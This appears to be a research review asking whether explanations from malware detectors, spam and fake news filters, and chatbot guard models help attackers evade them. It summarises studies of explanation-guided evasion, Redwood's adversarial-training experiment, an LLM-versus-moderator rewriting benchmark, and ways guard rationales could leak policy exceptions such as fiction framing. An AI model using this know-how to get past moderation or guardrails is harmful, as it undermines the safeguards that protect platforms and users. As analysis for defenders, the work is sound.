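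The highest success rate that Aryal and colleagues report, 75.6%, came from changing a part of the file that a program needs intact in order to run, so it is not a real evasion rate. The researchers made those changes only to study how attribution relates to evasion. The equivalent rates for the parts they could alter safely were between about 7% and 43%.

They also tested whether one general explanation would work for many files. Attributions averaged over 500 programs did not match those of an individual program, because the same part can be in a different place in each file. They concluded that an attacker would need a separate explanation for each program. A leaked summary of what usually influences a detector like this one would probably help an attacker less than explanations for a particular file.

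In *Explainability-Guided Adversarial Attacks on Transformer-Based Malware Detectors using Control Flow Graphs* (April 2026), Wheeler, Aryal and Gupta attacked a newer kind of detector, which uses the language model RoBERTa to read a short text summary of how a program's parts connect. They had full access to the model and used Integrated Gradients to find the items in the summary that made a program look malicious, then replaced them.

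Their conclusion gives a success rate of 94% on the larger of two datasets, which had about 148,000 programs, but none of the averages in their results is 94%. Average success on that dataset was between 61.5% and 69.9% across all the programs they attacked, depending on how many rounds the attack ran. Higher figures, from 85.4% to 97.0%, leave out programs for which the method found nothing to change. An attacker with one particular program to disguise can't leave it out, so the lower range is more realistic.

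Wheeler and colleagues changed the summary that the detector reads but did not build files to match, so the altered samples were not programs. The researchers say that building such files may be difficult but is possible in theory.

They also ran no version of the attack without explanations. The detector's input was only 16 items from each program, so replacing several of them changes much of it. Replacing items at random might have worked nearly as well, or it might have failed almost every time. The experiment therefore shows that the detector is fragile, but not that explanations helped.

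### A stronger comparison

*Explainer-guided Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Binary Code Similarity Detection Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) has one of the better controls. The attacked models score how similar two pieces of compiled code are, rather than labelling files as malicious. Analysts use these scores to recognise variants of known malware or copies of vulnerable code. The attacker tried to make one function look like an unrelated one while keeping its behaviour the same.

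An existing attack found the influential instructions in a function by removing each one in turn and measuring the effect on the score. Chen and colleagues replaced that search with explanations, using LIME for two of the models and a similar method for the other two, and made the same kinds of changes as the earlier attack. The attacker needed to know which features the models used, but could compute the explanations from the models' outputs.

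They tried both attacks on 100 functions. In the easiest version of the task, an attack succeeded if at least one of four target functions ranked among the model's top five matches for the altered function, out of a pool of 128.

| Model | No changes | Existing attack | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 41–42% | 78% | 81% |
| jTrans | 49% | 82% | 91% |
| Gemini | 53% | 63% | 67% |
| GMN | 65–67% | 70% | 79% |

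Explanations added three to nine points. The "no changes" column shows that roughly half of the functions met this goal before anyone altered them, which is a reason for caution about success rates in general. With a larger pool of 512 functions, the guided attack gained four to ten points on three models but did one point worse on GMN. It also did slightly worse than the existing attack on some harder versions of the task against GMN.

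The time saved was also modest. For Gemini, explanations cut the search for influential instructions from 451 seconds to 33, but the search was a small part of the work, and total time fell by about a tenth at most. When Chen and colleagues tried the altered functions on models other than the one they had explained, the explanation-guided versions did better in eight of twelve pairings and worse in four, with differences of at most five points.

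This result resembles Magara and colleagues' finding that a good attack without explanations can match one that uses them. The explanations did help here, but the attacker could already do the same thing more slowly without them.

### Using the same methods to test detectors

Developers can use explanation-guided attacks to find weaknesses before someone else does. *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks* (Amich and Eshete, 2021) examines why an attack works, which a success rate alone does not show. For example, an attacker may change twenty features when only three of the changes mattered. Amich and Eshete attacked seven malware detectors and one image classifier without using explanations, then used LIME or SHAP to check whether each change had pushed the verdict in the intended direction.

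On average, 36% of the changes had pushed the detector's verdict the wrong way. In 45% of the altered samples, the changes were only loosely connected with the new verdict. A developer learns from this which features a detector is too sensitive to and which ones are hard to tamper with.

An attacker can use the same information. When Amich and Eshete repeated their attacks using explanations to choose which features to change, the models' accuracy on the altered samples fell by a further 13.4 points on average. The further drop ranged from 0.4 points for a neural network trained on EMBER to 29 points for a decision-tree detector trained on the same data. The researchers altered only lists of features, not files. They also graded the changes with the same explanation methods they used to choose them, so the grades were bound to improve, but this does not affect the accuracy results.

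Sun and colleagues built a testing framework on the same idea and presented it in a talk titled *Mate! Are You Really Aware?* (2023). The framework goes further than most of the other work because it produces altered Android apps, with changes designed to preserve their behaviour. The researchers used SHAP to pick features that were influential across many malicious apps. As a control, they picked the same number of features using simple statistics, such as which ones are common in harmless apps and rare in malicious ones.

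A decision-tree detector that the researchers could inspect fully caught 96.9% of the original malware, 76.9% after the changes based on statistics, and 14.4% after the changes based on explanations. Against three other detectors, the changes based on statistics, which served as the control, cut detection by 65% to 83%, so explanations had less room to reduce it further.

Even the dramatic result doesn't isolate the effect of explanations, because the guided attack used the model as well as the dataset, while the control used only the dataset. Someone with full access to a detector can find its weak points in other ways, and Sun and colleagues did not compare their method with any of those. They excluded two well-known gradient-based attacks because these make arbitrary changes that would break an app.

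The researchers also submitted the apps to 60 commercial antivirus engines, whose workings they did not know. On average, 33.7 engines flagged the original malware, 27.4 flagged the apps altered using statistics, and 23.3 flagged those altered using explanations. In their introduction, Sun and colleagues describe the last result as bypassing 36.7 of the 60 engines, but 26.3 had already missed the original malware. The changes based on explanations therefore evaded about ten more engines on average than the original malware did, and about four more than the changes based on statistics.

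One would expect the smaller effect when the explanation describes a different model from the target. Sun and colleagues tested this by running apps altered to evade one detector through another. In one pairing, every altered app got through, and in another the second detector still caught 84% of them. Success mostly depended on whether the two detectors relied on the same features. This supports the idea behind the 2020 attack, but suggests that evasion transfers between detectors much less dependably than similarity scores above 0.9 imply.

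The framework may also help developers make a detector harder to evade. After the researchers retrained the decision-tree detector without the features that SHAP had singled out, it caught about 78% of a set of altered apps, up from less than 15% before, but about seven percentage points less of the unaltered malware. This was an easy test, though, because the alterations targeted features chosen by another method, and nobody used explanations of the retrained detector to attack it again. Other researchers have kept the detector's features and tried to recognise altered inputs by their unusual attribution patterns.

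A vendor can run all of these tests without sharing the explanations outside the company. Sun and colleagues released their program for altering apps and the altered apps only for approved academic use, and they did not name the antivirus products.

### What a public explanation would add

The size of the gain depends heavily on what each team compared its attack with, and on whose model it explained.

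| Study | Model explained | Attack without explanations | Gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenberg and colleagues | Attacker's substitute | Random order | 1 to 34 |
| Aryal and colleagues | The target | First stretch of the file | 5 to 30 |
| Wheeler and colleagues | The target | None | Unknown |
| Chen and colleagues, easiest task | The target | Established attack | −1 to 10 |
| Amich and Eshete | The target | Same attack, unguided | 0.4 to 29 |
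| Sun and colleagues, inspected detectors | The target | Dataset statistics | Up to 63 |
| Sun and colleagues, antivirus engines | Attacker's own model | Dataset statistics | 7 |

These figures come from different tasks, so they can't be ranked against each other. But the studies that found gains above 30 points compared explanations with a random order or simple statistics, while the one team that started from an established attack found a gain of at most ten points. Real attackers will use the best method available, so the smaller gains are probably closer to what explanations would add in practice.

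White-box studies can show that a detector's attributions point to real weaknesses, but not that publishing the attributions is dangerous, because anyone with the weights can compute them without the operator's help. The same is true of studies in which attackers compute explanations from a substitute model, since those attacks don't depend on whether the operator publishes explanations either.

That decision matters most for someone who has only verdicts and a limited number of queries. Such a person might receive a short list of reasons for one blocked file, not a SHAP value for every byte. An explanation could save them many queries, as it did for Quan and colleagues with photographs, but none of these malware studies measured that. Rosenberg and colleagues thought their method would have to use fewer queries before it would be useful against detectors that run in the cloud, and they left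 that to future work.

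## Have explanations helped people and programs get past text filters?

People got past text filters long before anyone explained how the filters worked, and they still do. Explanations may help them do it faster. In the one controlled experiment with human attackers, a tool that combined explanations with suggested replacements cut the time per success by about a third. Experiments with automated attacks are less informative, because most didn't include the same attack without the explanation for comparison.

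Text gives an attacker more freedom than a program file does, because a rewritten message only has to keep its meaning for a reader, while an altered program still has to run. Attackers can therefore find workable changes more easily, but their success is harder to measure because somebody has to judge whether each altered text is still harmful.

### Spam filters that explained nothing

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured the effect of padding spam with words that the filter associates with legitimate email, which spammers were already doing. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that volunteer Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate, and tested them on 10,000 later messages.

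Both filters worked like the example filter in the first section, with a weight for each feature and a threshold, but they had almost 290,000 features. One of them, a naive Bayes filter, set the weight of each word by comparing how often it appeared in the two kinds of mail:

$$w_i = \log \frac{P(\text{word}_i \mid \text{spam})}{P(\text{word}_i \mid \text{legitimate})}$$

A word that appears in 0.1% of spam and 1% of legitimate messages gets a weight of log 0.1, or about −2.3. Like feature C in the example filter, it makes a message less likely to be blocked. The other filter, a maximum entropy model, learned its weights by a different method. To compare the two, Lowd and Meek rescaled the weights so that adding words whose weights total −1 would get half of the blocked spam through.

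A spammer with no access to the filter has to guess which words are favourable. Random dictionary words backfired, because so much spam already contained them. Lists based on public collections of ordinary text and spam worked better. With the best list for each filter, 112 added words were enough for naive Bayes and 149 for maximum entropy. But the best list for one filter was the worst for the other, and picking the wrong one would have raised the number to 257 or 735, depending on the filter.

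A spammer who could send test messages and see which ones the filter blocked needed only about 30 words to get past either filter, even though the operator had explained nothing.

The weights also limited how much a full explanation could have helped. The most favourable feature in the maximum entropy filter had a weight of −0.63, so even someone who knew every weight would have needed at least two words. In the naive Bayes filter, the corresponding weight was −0.13 and the minimum was eight words. Using verdicts alone, the spammer had therefore achieved roughly four fifths of the largest possible reduction in the number of words. A published list of weights would also have made the test messages unnecessary, which could matter a great deal to someone whose account the operator might close.

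The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes at the same rate of false positives, but its weights were more extreme. So a more accurate filter can be more vulnerable to someone who knows how it works.

The spammers in this study were looking for favourable words to add to their messages. The usual explanation of a blocked message would not have revealed those words, because it mainly shows which words to remove. LIME lists only words that are in the message. SHAP can also score absent words, but most words are absent from most messages, so the absence of any one word is close to average and its score is tiny.

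In a companion work, *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek generalized the same idea to the problem of learning enough about a classifier to attack it. They pointed out that earlier research had assumed an attacker with perfect knowledge, and they presented efficient methods for attackers who start with less. In preliminary tests, however, frequent retraining on recent mail was an effective response to the padding.

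### Fake news detectors and SHAP

Nearly two decades later, researchers began using explanation methods against text classifiers. In *When explainability turns into a threat*, Kozik, Ficco and colleagues (2024) used SHAP to find the words and phrases that most influenced a fake news detector, then changed them to flip the detector's classification while preserving the message's meaning.

The abstract describes this as the first research to demonstrate "the sinister side of xAI" (explainable AI) by experiment. It may be the first for fake news, but Rosenberg and colleagues had used explanations to attack malware detectors four years earlier. The abstract supports the claim with "various examples" and gives no success rate. Examples can show that an attack is possible, but not how often it works or whether someone who changed the most striking words by intuition would have done as well.

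In *A New Attack Surface*, Ahmed and Spezzano (2026) targeted fake news detectors by adding comments beneath an article, which some detectors read along with the article, without changing the article itself. They used SHAP to identify words that pushed the verdict towards "fake" or "real", then had a language model write plausible comments containing those words. They tested the comments on three detectors (dEFEND, TextCNN and RoBERTa) and compared the results with those of earlier comment attacks.

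This study did measure success rates, but its abstract gives no figures. The abstract reports higher success than existing methods, yet also calls the new method only "competitive" with them. The reported success rates of earlier methods were already high. *Adversarial Analysis of Fake News Detectors* reports that one of them, MALCOM, forced the verdict its users wanted more than 93% of the time.

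OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2026), a vendor's summary, does list rates for each detector. These second-hand figures deserve little weight, but they illustrate how misleading an average could be. According to the summary, the comments changed the verdict from "fake" to "real" every time against TextCNN, the least accurate of the three detectors, but only about 3.5% of the time against each of the other two. The summary also states that the SHAP values came from a substitute model. If so, the attack did not require any detector's operator to provide an explanation.

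A test of SHAP's contribution would have the same language model write comments for the same articles without the list of influential words, or with a randomly chosen list. Rosenberg and colleagues tried to make a similar comparison with malware. The abstract mentions only comparisons with rival attacks, which differ in how they obtain the comments as well as in whether they use explanations. A modern language model might beat an older comment generator even without SHAP.

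### What the rates look like when researchers report them

Gniewkowski, Walkowiak and colleagues (2025) reported detailed rates for a SHAP-guided attack in *Precise Language Deception*, but they tested it on classifiers that sort articles by topic, which people have little reason to evade. The method still resembles the attacks on fake news detectors, and the results are a useful check on the stronger claims.

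The researchers attacked a BERT model trained for the task and two chatbots, OpenChat and GPT-4o-mini, which they simply asked to name the topic. They had no access to GPT-4o-mini's weights, but its interface returned probabilities with its answers. They used these to calculate SHAP values themselves, by removing parts of a text and measuring how the probabilities changed.

They used a small set of texts to compile a general ranking of influential words for each classifier. A program then altered high-ranking words in other texts in one of two ways, and discarded any version that scored too low on similarity to the original. The table shows how often the attack turned a classifier's correct answer into a wrong one on 6,840 English news items and 358 Polish encyclopaedia articles. The ranges cover the two ways of altering words.

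| Classifier | English news | Polish articles |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2.3–3.0% | 1.7–10.9% |
| OpenChat | 7.4–7.9% | 0–0.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.7% | 0.3–0.8% |

Nine attempts in ten failed even in the best case, though the paper describes the attacks as highly effective. The limit on how much a text could change probably explains some of the failures. A spammer who only needs a message to stay readable can change far more.

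The attack usually succeeded more often on the texts used to build the ranking than on new ones. Against BERT, one version worked on 20% of the Polish articles used for the ranking, compared with 10.9% of the new ones. That 20% is only eight of 40 articles, but the difference still fits what Aryal and colleagues found with malware, where a general explanation was a poor guide to any particular file.

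Gniewkowski and colleagues did not run the attack with randomly chosen words as a control. The closest comparison comes from a second experiment, in which the attacker tried to make the model choose a particular wrong topic, using either the ordinary explanation-based ranking of words or one tailored to that topic. On the English news, the tailored ranking raised the average success rate against BERT from 0.7% to 2.3% with one way of altering words, and from 1.3% to 3.0% with the other. Against the two chatbots, it changed the rate by about half a percentage point at most.

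The paper's conclusion adds that attacks guided by explanations succeed about as often as a brute-force search, with far fewer queries. That would be an important advantage because many attackers are limited by the number of attempts they can make, but the paper reports no brute-force results for comparison.

### An experiment with human attackers

Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, timed people as they tried to fool a text filter (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*). A program read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth, and the filter had to block any fourth sentence that introduced a new injury to a character. The researchers chose injuries because people without special training can recognise them.

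In a test on 100,033 ordinary text continuations, the first version of the filter missed only two of the 2,447 that described injuries. It did this with a very strict threshold, which also made it block about a quarter of the harmless continuations. A story generator can discard a blocked continuation and write another, but few platforms could accept blocking a quarter of their users' harmless posts.

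The researchers then hired contractors to write passages that described an injury but would still get past the filter. Some contractors used a tool that highlighted the words most likely to affect the filter's score. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool offered plausible replacements, sorted by how much each would lower the score. The table gives the average time per successful passage, with 95% confidence intervals.

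| Filter | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 minutes (16–24) | 13 minutes (12–14) |
| After adversarial training | 44 minutes (31–67) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

The tool cut the average time by 35% against the original filter and by 41% against the retrained one. The intervals within each row do not overlap, so neither difference is likely to be due to chance. The size of the second reduction is much less certain, because the average of 44 minutes could plausibly be anywhere from 31 to 67.

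The comparison also has a more realistic baseline than most of the automated experiments. Contractors who wrote passages by hand earlier in the project could check the filter's score as they worked. If that was also true here, the tool helped them beyond what they could learn from the score. A platform that shows users only whether a post went through gives them less information than either group had.

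#### Highlighting or suggestions?

The highlighting is an explanation in the ordinary sense, since it is a form of feature attribution. But every contractor who had the highlighting also had the suggestions, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Separating their effects would take four groups: one with neither feature, one with only the highlighting, one with only the suggestions, and one with both. Ziegler and colleagues listed the relative value of different tools as a question for future work.

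There are reasons to suspect that most of the benefit came from the suggestions. The highlighting was based on the size of the gradient for each word, without its sign, so it showed contractors where a change would matter but not which change would lower the score. The list of suggestions supplied that information. Quan and colleagues found only limited gains from image explanations that lacked it.

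The suggestions are also harder to classify. Each one resembled a counterfactual explanation, because it showed how a particular change would affect the score. But a program that can read the score could compile the same kind of list by trying one replacement after another, without looking inside the filter. A separate language model supplied the plausible words, so contractors did not have to think of alternatives. Some of the time they saved may therefore have had nothing to do with learning how the filter works.

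In *Trick Me If You Can*, Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) had people write questions that computer question-answering systems would get wrong. Their tool also highlighted influential words, and Ziegler and colleagues describe the suggestions as their own addition. In that sense, the earlier tool is closer to a pure explanation. But comparing the two projects can't show what the suggestions added, because writing difficult questions is a different task from disguising an injury, and the systems were of different kinds.

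Ziegler and colleagues write that most earlier projects of this kind had picked tasks that were hard for models, so people could easily find failures unaided. They built a tool to help their contractors only after the first round of retraining had made their own filter difficult to fool.

#### How serious were the successes?

Many of the passages that got past the filter were borderline. Some only implied an injury, for example by mentioning that a character had died earlier. Labellers disagreed about 10.2% of the adversarial passages, compared with 0.4% of ordinary text. Because of a misunderstanding with a supplier, they had no "unsure" option for the test passages, so they marked many doubtful cases as injuries.

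This limits what we can infer from the times, because an evader usually wants to convey a particular harmful message, and a hint that a reader might miss is not much use. One of the researchers, using the tool, took about an hour to write a passage in which a character unambiguously died. Nobody measured how long this would have taken without the tool, so the time saved in serious evasion could be more or less than a third.

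#### What the retraining achieved

Adversarial training means finding inputs that a model gets wrong and training it on them. Ziegler and colleagues did this in three rounds, using 1,492 passages that contractors wrote by hand, 12,514 automatic paraphrases and 4,904 passages written with the tool. Afterward, the average time to get a passage past the filter rose from 20 to 44 minutes without the tool (a factor of 2.2, 95% interval 1.5 to 3.5) and from 13 to 26 minutes with it. The filter's error rate on ordinary text hardly changed.

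Against the retrained filter, a contractor with the tool needed 26 minutes, longer than the 20 minutes a contractor without it had needed before retraining. For this filter, retraining more than made up for the advantage the tool gave, although the two confidence intervals meet at 24 minutes. However, the test used the same kinds of attack that the filter had been trained on, so people with other tactics might have got through sooner. The researchers call for a more varied set of stronger attacks.

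The tool saved seven minutes per success against the original filter and 18 minutes against the retrained one. If the same holds elsewhere, explanations help attackers more when the classifier is harder to fool by guessing.

### Do real evaders need explanations?

In *EvoHarmBench*, Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) collected 5,002 posts that had escaped moderation on Chinese e-commerce, social media and local-service platforms until other users reported them. The posts included advertising, gambling and fraud, abuse, pornography and spam, and all appeared to have been worded to avoid detection. Content moderation specialists worked out what each post meant and how its author had disguised it.

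The collection shows that many people evade working filters, but it can't show how often they succeed, because it leaves out every post that the platforms caught. A finished post also doesn't show how its author learned what would work. The author may have guessed, copied someone else, tried several versions or read a notice from the platform. Jian and colleagues argue that users revise their posts in response to moderation, and anyone can see the simplest result of moderation, which is whether a post stays up.

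They then automated the process. One language model rewrote the posts and another moderated them, and the rewriting strategy changed over twelve rounds according to what had failed. An attempt counted as a success only if the moderator passed the text and a further check found the harmful meaning still recognisable. Seven leading language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, let through 80.3% of the posts on average. The figure ranged from 73.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 88.8% for GLM 5.1. Six smaller models averaged 91.2%. Most of the improvement came in the early rounds.

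| Type of content | Average success against the seven leading models |
|---|---|
| Abuse | 62.5% |
| Spam and flooding | 78.0% |
| Advertising and traffic diversion | 82.2% |
| Gambling and fraud | 89.8% |
| Pornography | 91.7% |

The 80.3% rate may not reflect what attackers can achieve without explanations. For scoring, the moderator's answer was a plain pass or block, but the model that revised the strategy also received feedback on each sample. The main text does not specify whether this feedback included the moderator's reasons. If it did, explanations may have contributed to the result, and a second run with the reasons removed would show how much.

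The figure has other weaknesses. When the language model that checked for harmful meaning declared a disguised post still recognisable, human judges disagreed about one time in six. Jian and colleagues found that the model more often made the opposite error, so they regard the success rate as conservative. The posts had all got past a real filter before the experiment, so they were not a typical sample of harmful text. The benchmark also contains no harmless posts, so a moderator could have earned a perfect score by blocking everything.

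*Attacking misinformation detection using adversarial examples generated by language models* (2025) describes another attack that doesn't rely on the operator's reasons. It starts from a language model's rephrasings of a text and keeps to a realistic number of queries. That limit matters because an experiment that allows thousands of attempts without penalty understates how much explanations would help someone who loses an account after ten attempts.

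Apruzzese and colleagues (2023) make the more general argument in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, a position paper on the gap between academic research and security practice. They argue that evidence from real incidents suggests attackers mostly use simple tactics, and that this is why security teams have not prioritised defences against sophisticated algorithms.

If that is right, few spammers will calculate SHAP values for a filter, and publishing attributions for every word would make little difference to most of them. The argument is much less reassuring about plain-language explanations, because someone who would never compute a gradient can still read which phrase caused a block and act on it at once. Such an explanation would most help people who have only a few attempts or who face a filter as resistant as Redwood's. In the experiments on spam, fake news and injuries, the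 attackers had at most verdicts, scores, SHAP values, or highlighted words with suggested replacements, and none measured the effect of a written reason.

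## What do guard models for chatbots reveal when they explain a verdict?

Guard models can explain their verdicts in writing, a form of explanation that the experiments on text filters never tested. Some write a paragraph about every verdict, while others highlight words or report which of the model's internal concepts were active. Developers usually measure the accuracy of the verdicts but seldom check whether the explanations describe how the guard reached them. An explanation that only sounds right may satisfy a blocked user but give them little help in evading the guard.

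### Where the guard sits

*GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard that gives three verdicts at once: whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the chatbot refused. The operator's software uses these verdicts to determine what to block and what to tell the user.

Large operators use several guards in sequence. At OpenAI, small, fast classifiers pick out content on subjects such as biology and self-harm, and a slower model called Safety Reasoner then reviews it, according to *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). OpenAI keeps Safety Reasoner private but has released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight version of the same approach. It takes a written policy and the content to judge, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. A traditional guard isn't given the policy and learns it indirectly from thousands of labelled examples.

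### Four forms of explanation

Two research systems produce other kinds of explanation. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) introduces LEG, which highlights words in the user's message. *LLMSymGuard* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2025) describes a system of the same name, earlier called ConceptGuard, which looks for concepts in the chatbot's internal activity. The table shows what each kind of explanation might look like for a request to "hack into an account and steal personal data". The highlighted words come from LEG's training data, and the other entries are invented.

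| Form | Possible explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Category label | Cybercrime | Llama Guard |
| Highlighted words | "hack", "steal personal data" | LEG |
| Written rationale | The user wants to enter someone's account without permission | GuardReasoner, gpt-oss-safeguard |
| Internal concepts | A feature linked to crime and policing was active | LLMSymGuard |

An attacker probably learns least from the category label, because someone who asks for help with a crime already knows what kind of crime it is. The label can still help an innocent user see how the guard misclassified the request.

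### Do the highlighted words matter to the verdict?

LEG is a small model with two classifiers on top of one shared network. One classifier judges the whole message and the other marks individual words. Despite the shared network, the design doesn't force the verdict to depend on the marked words.

Islam and Surdeanu created training labels by asking GPT-4o-mini why each message was safe and then why it was unsafe, so one question always had a false premise. If the model rejected that premise and accepted the true one, they kept the words it had named both times.

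They scored the highlighting with F1, which combines the share of marked words that were relevant with the share of relevant words that the guard marked. The largest version of LEG scored 79.6, 75.8 and 66.0 out of 100 on three datasets. SHAP, applied to a similar classifier, scored at most 45.9, 39.9 and 21.5.

The scores in this comparison measure agreement with GPT-4o-mini's labels, which LEG was trained to imitate. SHAP measures which words moved a classifier's verdict, so it could be perfectly faithful to the classifier and still score badly. The comparison therefore does not show that SHAP is a worse account of how a classifier works. GPT-4o-mini's labels also agreed only moderately with those of a human expert, who marked 50 messages from each dataset.

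Islam and Surdeanu tested faithfulness separately by masking the words that LEG had marked most confidently and running the guard again. The table gives the F1 score for the largest version's verdicts when it was trained and tested on the same dataset.

| Dataset | Full message | One word masked | Two masked | Three masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 87.8 | 66.1 | 50.3 | 37.8 |
| WildGuardMix | 88.0 | 83.9 | 80.2 | 77.7 |
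| ToxicChat | 79.8 | 70.9 | 63.2 | 56.8 |

Masking the marked words clearly affected the guard's verdicts on AEGIS2.0. On WildGuardMix, the guard still flagged most harmful messages without them, so a user who saw three highlighted words would know only a small part of what the verdict depended on. The main results don't include a test that masks the same number of random words, which would show how much of each drop in detection came from damaging the message.

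These figures are not evasion rates, because the test can count a correct verdict as an error. It keeps the original label even after words are masked. If someone masks "hack" and "steal personal data" in the example request, the remaining text contains no harmful request, and a guard is right to pass it. A large drop may therefore mean that the guard relies on the harmful part of the message.

### Rationales that justify and rationales that decide

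A rationale is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the verdict, and plausible if a reader would accept it as a reason, whether or not it affected the verdict.

GuardReasoner's training is a reason to suspect the second. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o each request, the chatbot's answer and the correct labels, and had it write the reasoning. They trained their guard on about 127,000 of these examples, so it learned from justifications of labels that GPT-4o had already been given.

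Training on reasoning improved accuracy. The largest model's average F1 score across three tasks was 84.0, compared with 78.9 for the better of two versions trained on labels alone. But a model can learn more from examples that include reasoning without relying on the reasoning it later writes.

To test GuardReasoner's explanations, three annotators rechecked cases where its verdict disagreed with a dataset's label. They saw the verdict and explanation, and their agreement rate was 93.8%. With the corrected labels, the largest model's score on harmful requests rose from 81.1 to 89.9. This suggests that the explanations helped people check labels, or at least persuaded them. But no annotators relabelled the same cases without the explanations, and Liu and colleagues picked only GuardReasoner's apparent errors, so any correction was bound to favour it.

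*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) offers more direct evidence about guards trained in this way. When the researchers had the guard write its reasoning again, the verdict changed for only 5.08% of inputs. A guard that reasoned carefully would also tend to reach the same verdict twice, so this alone proves little. They also used the model's internal activity to estimate how strongly it leaned towards "harmful". The estimate was about 0.67 both early in the reasoning and just before the verdict, so the reasoning apparently justified a decision that the guard had already made.

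*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents ARBITER, a guard model that writes a short argument that a message is safe, then one that it is unsafe, and then weighs the two. If it classifies the message as unsafe, it also quotes the phrases responsible. Two annotators read its reasoning on 200 messages and found that the weighing agreed with the final verdict in about 85% of cases. In the rest, a reader who trusted the reasoning could have been misled about the verdict. In some of those cases, the weighing may have stopped before reaching a decision, because the training examples allowed only 40 tokens (roughly 30 words) for that step.

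The quoted phrases did better. When Islam and colleagues deleted all of them from messages that ARBITER had correctly flagged, its average confidence that the message was unsafe fell from 0.99 to between 0.19 and 0.56, depending on the dataset. They did not delete random phrases for comparison. The test is also ambiguous in the same way as LEG's, because the shortened message may have been harmless.

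A guard that receives a policy can also give a reason that fits the verdict but misstates the policy. *ConsisGuard* (2026) points out that most research on these guards evaluates only the final decision, which would not reveal this error. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) warns that the reasoning of gpt-oss-safeguard can contain invented content, including language that does not reflect the policy it was given.

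### Named concepts inside the model

LLMSymGuard reaches its verdict by applying a rule to the concepts it reports, so its stated reason is the actual basis for the verdict. Aswal and Hudelot trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, on a small Llama chatbot. Of the 8,192 features, 473 were active often enough to study, and 134 of those responded to meaningful content rather than punctuation or stock phrases. The guard blocks a message if enough of the 134 are active on the same word or part of a word.

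The best version of this rule blocked 78.8% of 250 harmful prompts and 21.6% of 250 safe ones. The smallest version of Llama Guard 3 blocked 39.2% of the harmful prompts and none of the safe ones. Aswal and Hudelot tried many settings and reported the best one, apparently chosen using the same prompts, so the rule might do worse on new ones. Even if it didn't, refusing a fifth of harmless requests would be impractical for most chatbots.

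The names are also much less exact than the rule. All 134 features responded to several categories of harm, and 131 responded strongly to "Illegal and Dangerous Activities". An operator could truthfully report which features caused a block, but a user who read the features' names would learn little about what to change. Someone who could measure the features directly would learn much more, and Aswal and Hudelot acknowledge that attackers might exploit their methods.

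### Which explanation would help an attacker more?

An explanation is useful to an attacker if it helps them predict how the guard will judge the next version of a message, and faithful explanations should do this better. If the guard blocked a message because of a particular phrase, a faithful highlight marks that phrase. With a rationale that is merely plausible, the attacker may rewrite something that made no difference to the verdict. Quan and colleagues found a similar effect with images, where attacks that used a loose approximation of the gradient soon stopped improving.

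As with other classifiers, an explanation is most likely to help someone evade a guard when the guard reacts to words that tend to accompany harm but aren't harmful in themselves. Innocent users also need an explanation most in these cases. For example, someone who asks how to "kill" a computer process can rephrase the question at once if the guard highlights that word.

A written rationale can help an attacker by revealing the operator's policy, even if it doesn't reflect how the guard reached its verdict. For example, it might mention an exception for fiction or medical questions, and the attacker could then present a harmful request as one of those. This requires the exception to be real, but the guard need not have considered it before reaching the verdict. An explanation that only highlights a word in the request would not reveal the exception. The danger of a written rationale may therefore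 depend as much on whether the policy is secret as on whether the rationale is faithful.

### What operators show, and to whom

The model card for OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* promotes "complete access" to the model's reasoning as an aid to debugging. It says the raw reasoning is for developers and safety practitioners, not general users. The card gives no reason for this restriction and does not mention evasion. The reasoning may contain invented content, which would be reason enough for the restriction, since a blocked user might mistake a made-up rule for the real one.

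OpenAI also chose not to train the reasoning directly, because it wants developers to be able to see how the model interprets a policy. Polishing the reasoning for the public could make it less informative to them. An operator could avoid this conflict by keeping the raw reasoning for staff and writing a separate, checked message for users. (Whether the law requires such a message is a separate question.)

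Chatbots have begun to give users more reasons for refusing. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how language models word refusals, examined 144 refusals in which GPT-4o gave no reason, and 72% were identical. Newer models varied their wording more and gave reasons. But these were the chatbots' own refusals. If a separate guard blocks a message and the chatbot then explains why, its explanation may have nothing to do with the guard's verdict.

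Producing a rationale for every message is also slow. ARBITER took 0.66 seconds per message, about ten times as long as a version that did not reason. Developers have found ways to keep some of the benefit of rationales without writing them out. The guard in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) was trained on written rationales but reasons in internal steps instead of text. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes LR-GUARD, which can turn such steps back into text on request and runs 19.4 times as fast as the guard it was trained from.

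An operator with a guard like LR-GUARD could choose to explain only the verdicts that someone appeals or audits. The reconstructed explanation closely resembles what the original guard would have generated, but that does not make it a faithful account of the faster guard's verdict.

### Withholding reasons when the weights are public

Anyone can download gpt-oss-safeguard, GuardReasoner or LEG. If an operator uses one of them unchanged, a moderately skilled attacker can run a copy and read its full explanation for any message, even if the operator hides explanations from users. Hiding them still keeps them from people who don't know how to run a model, who may include many ordinary rule-breakers.

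Even when a guard model's weights are public, the operator may keep other details secret. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the policy is part of the input, and each operator can write its own. An attacker who has the weights but not the policy must guess the policy, so their local copy is only a substitute for the operator's guard. In the malware experiments, attacks developed on one detector sometimes worked on another and sometimes mostly failed. Further training, an unpublished threshold or additional guards would create similar uncertainty.

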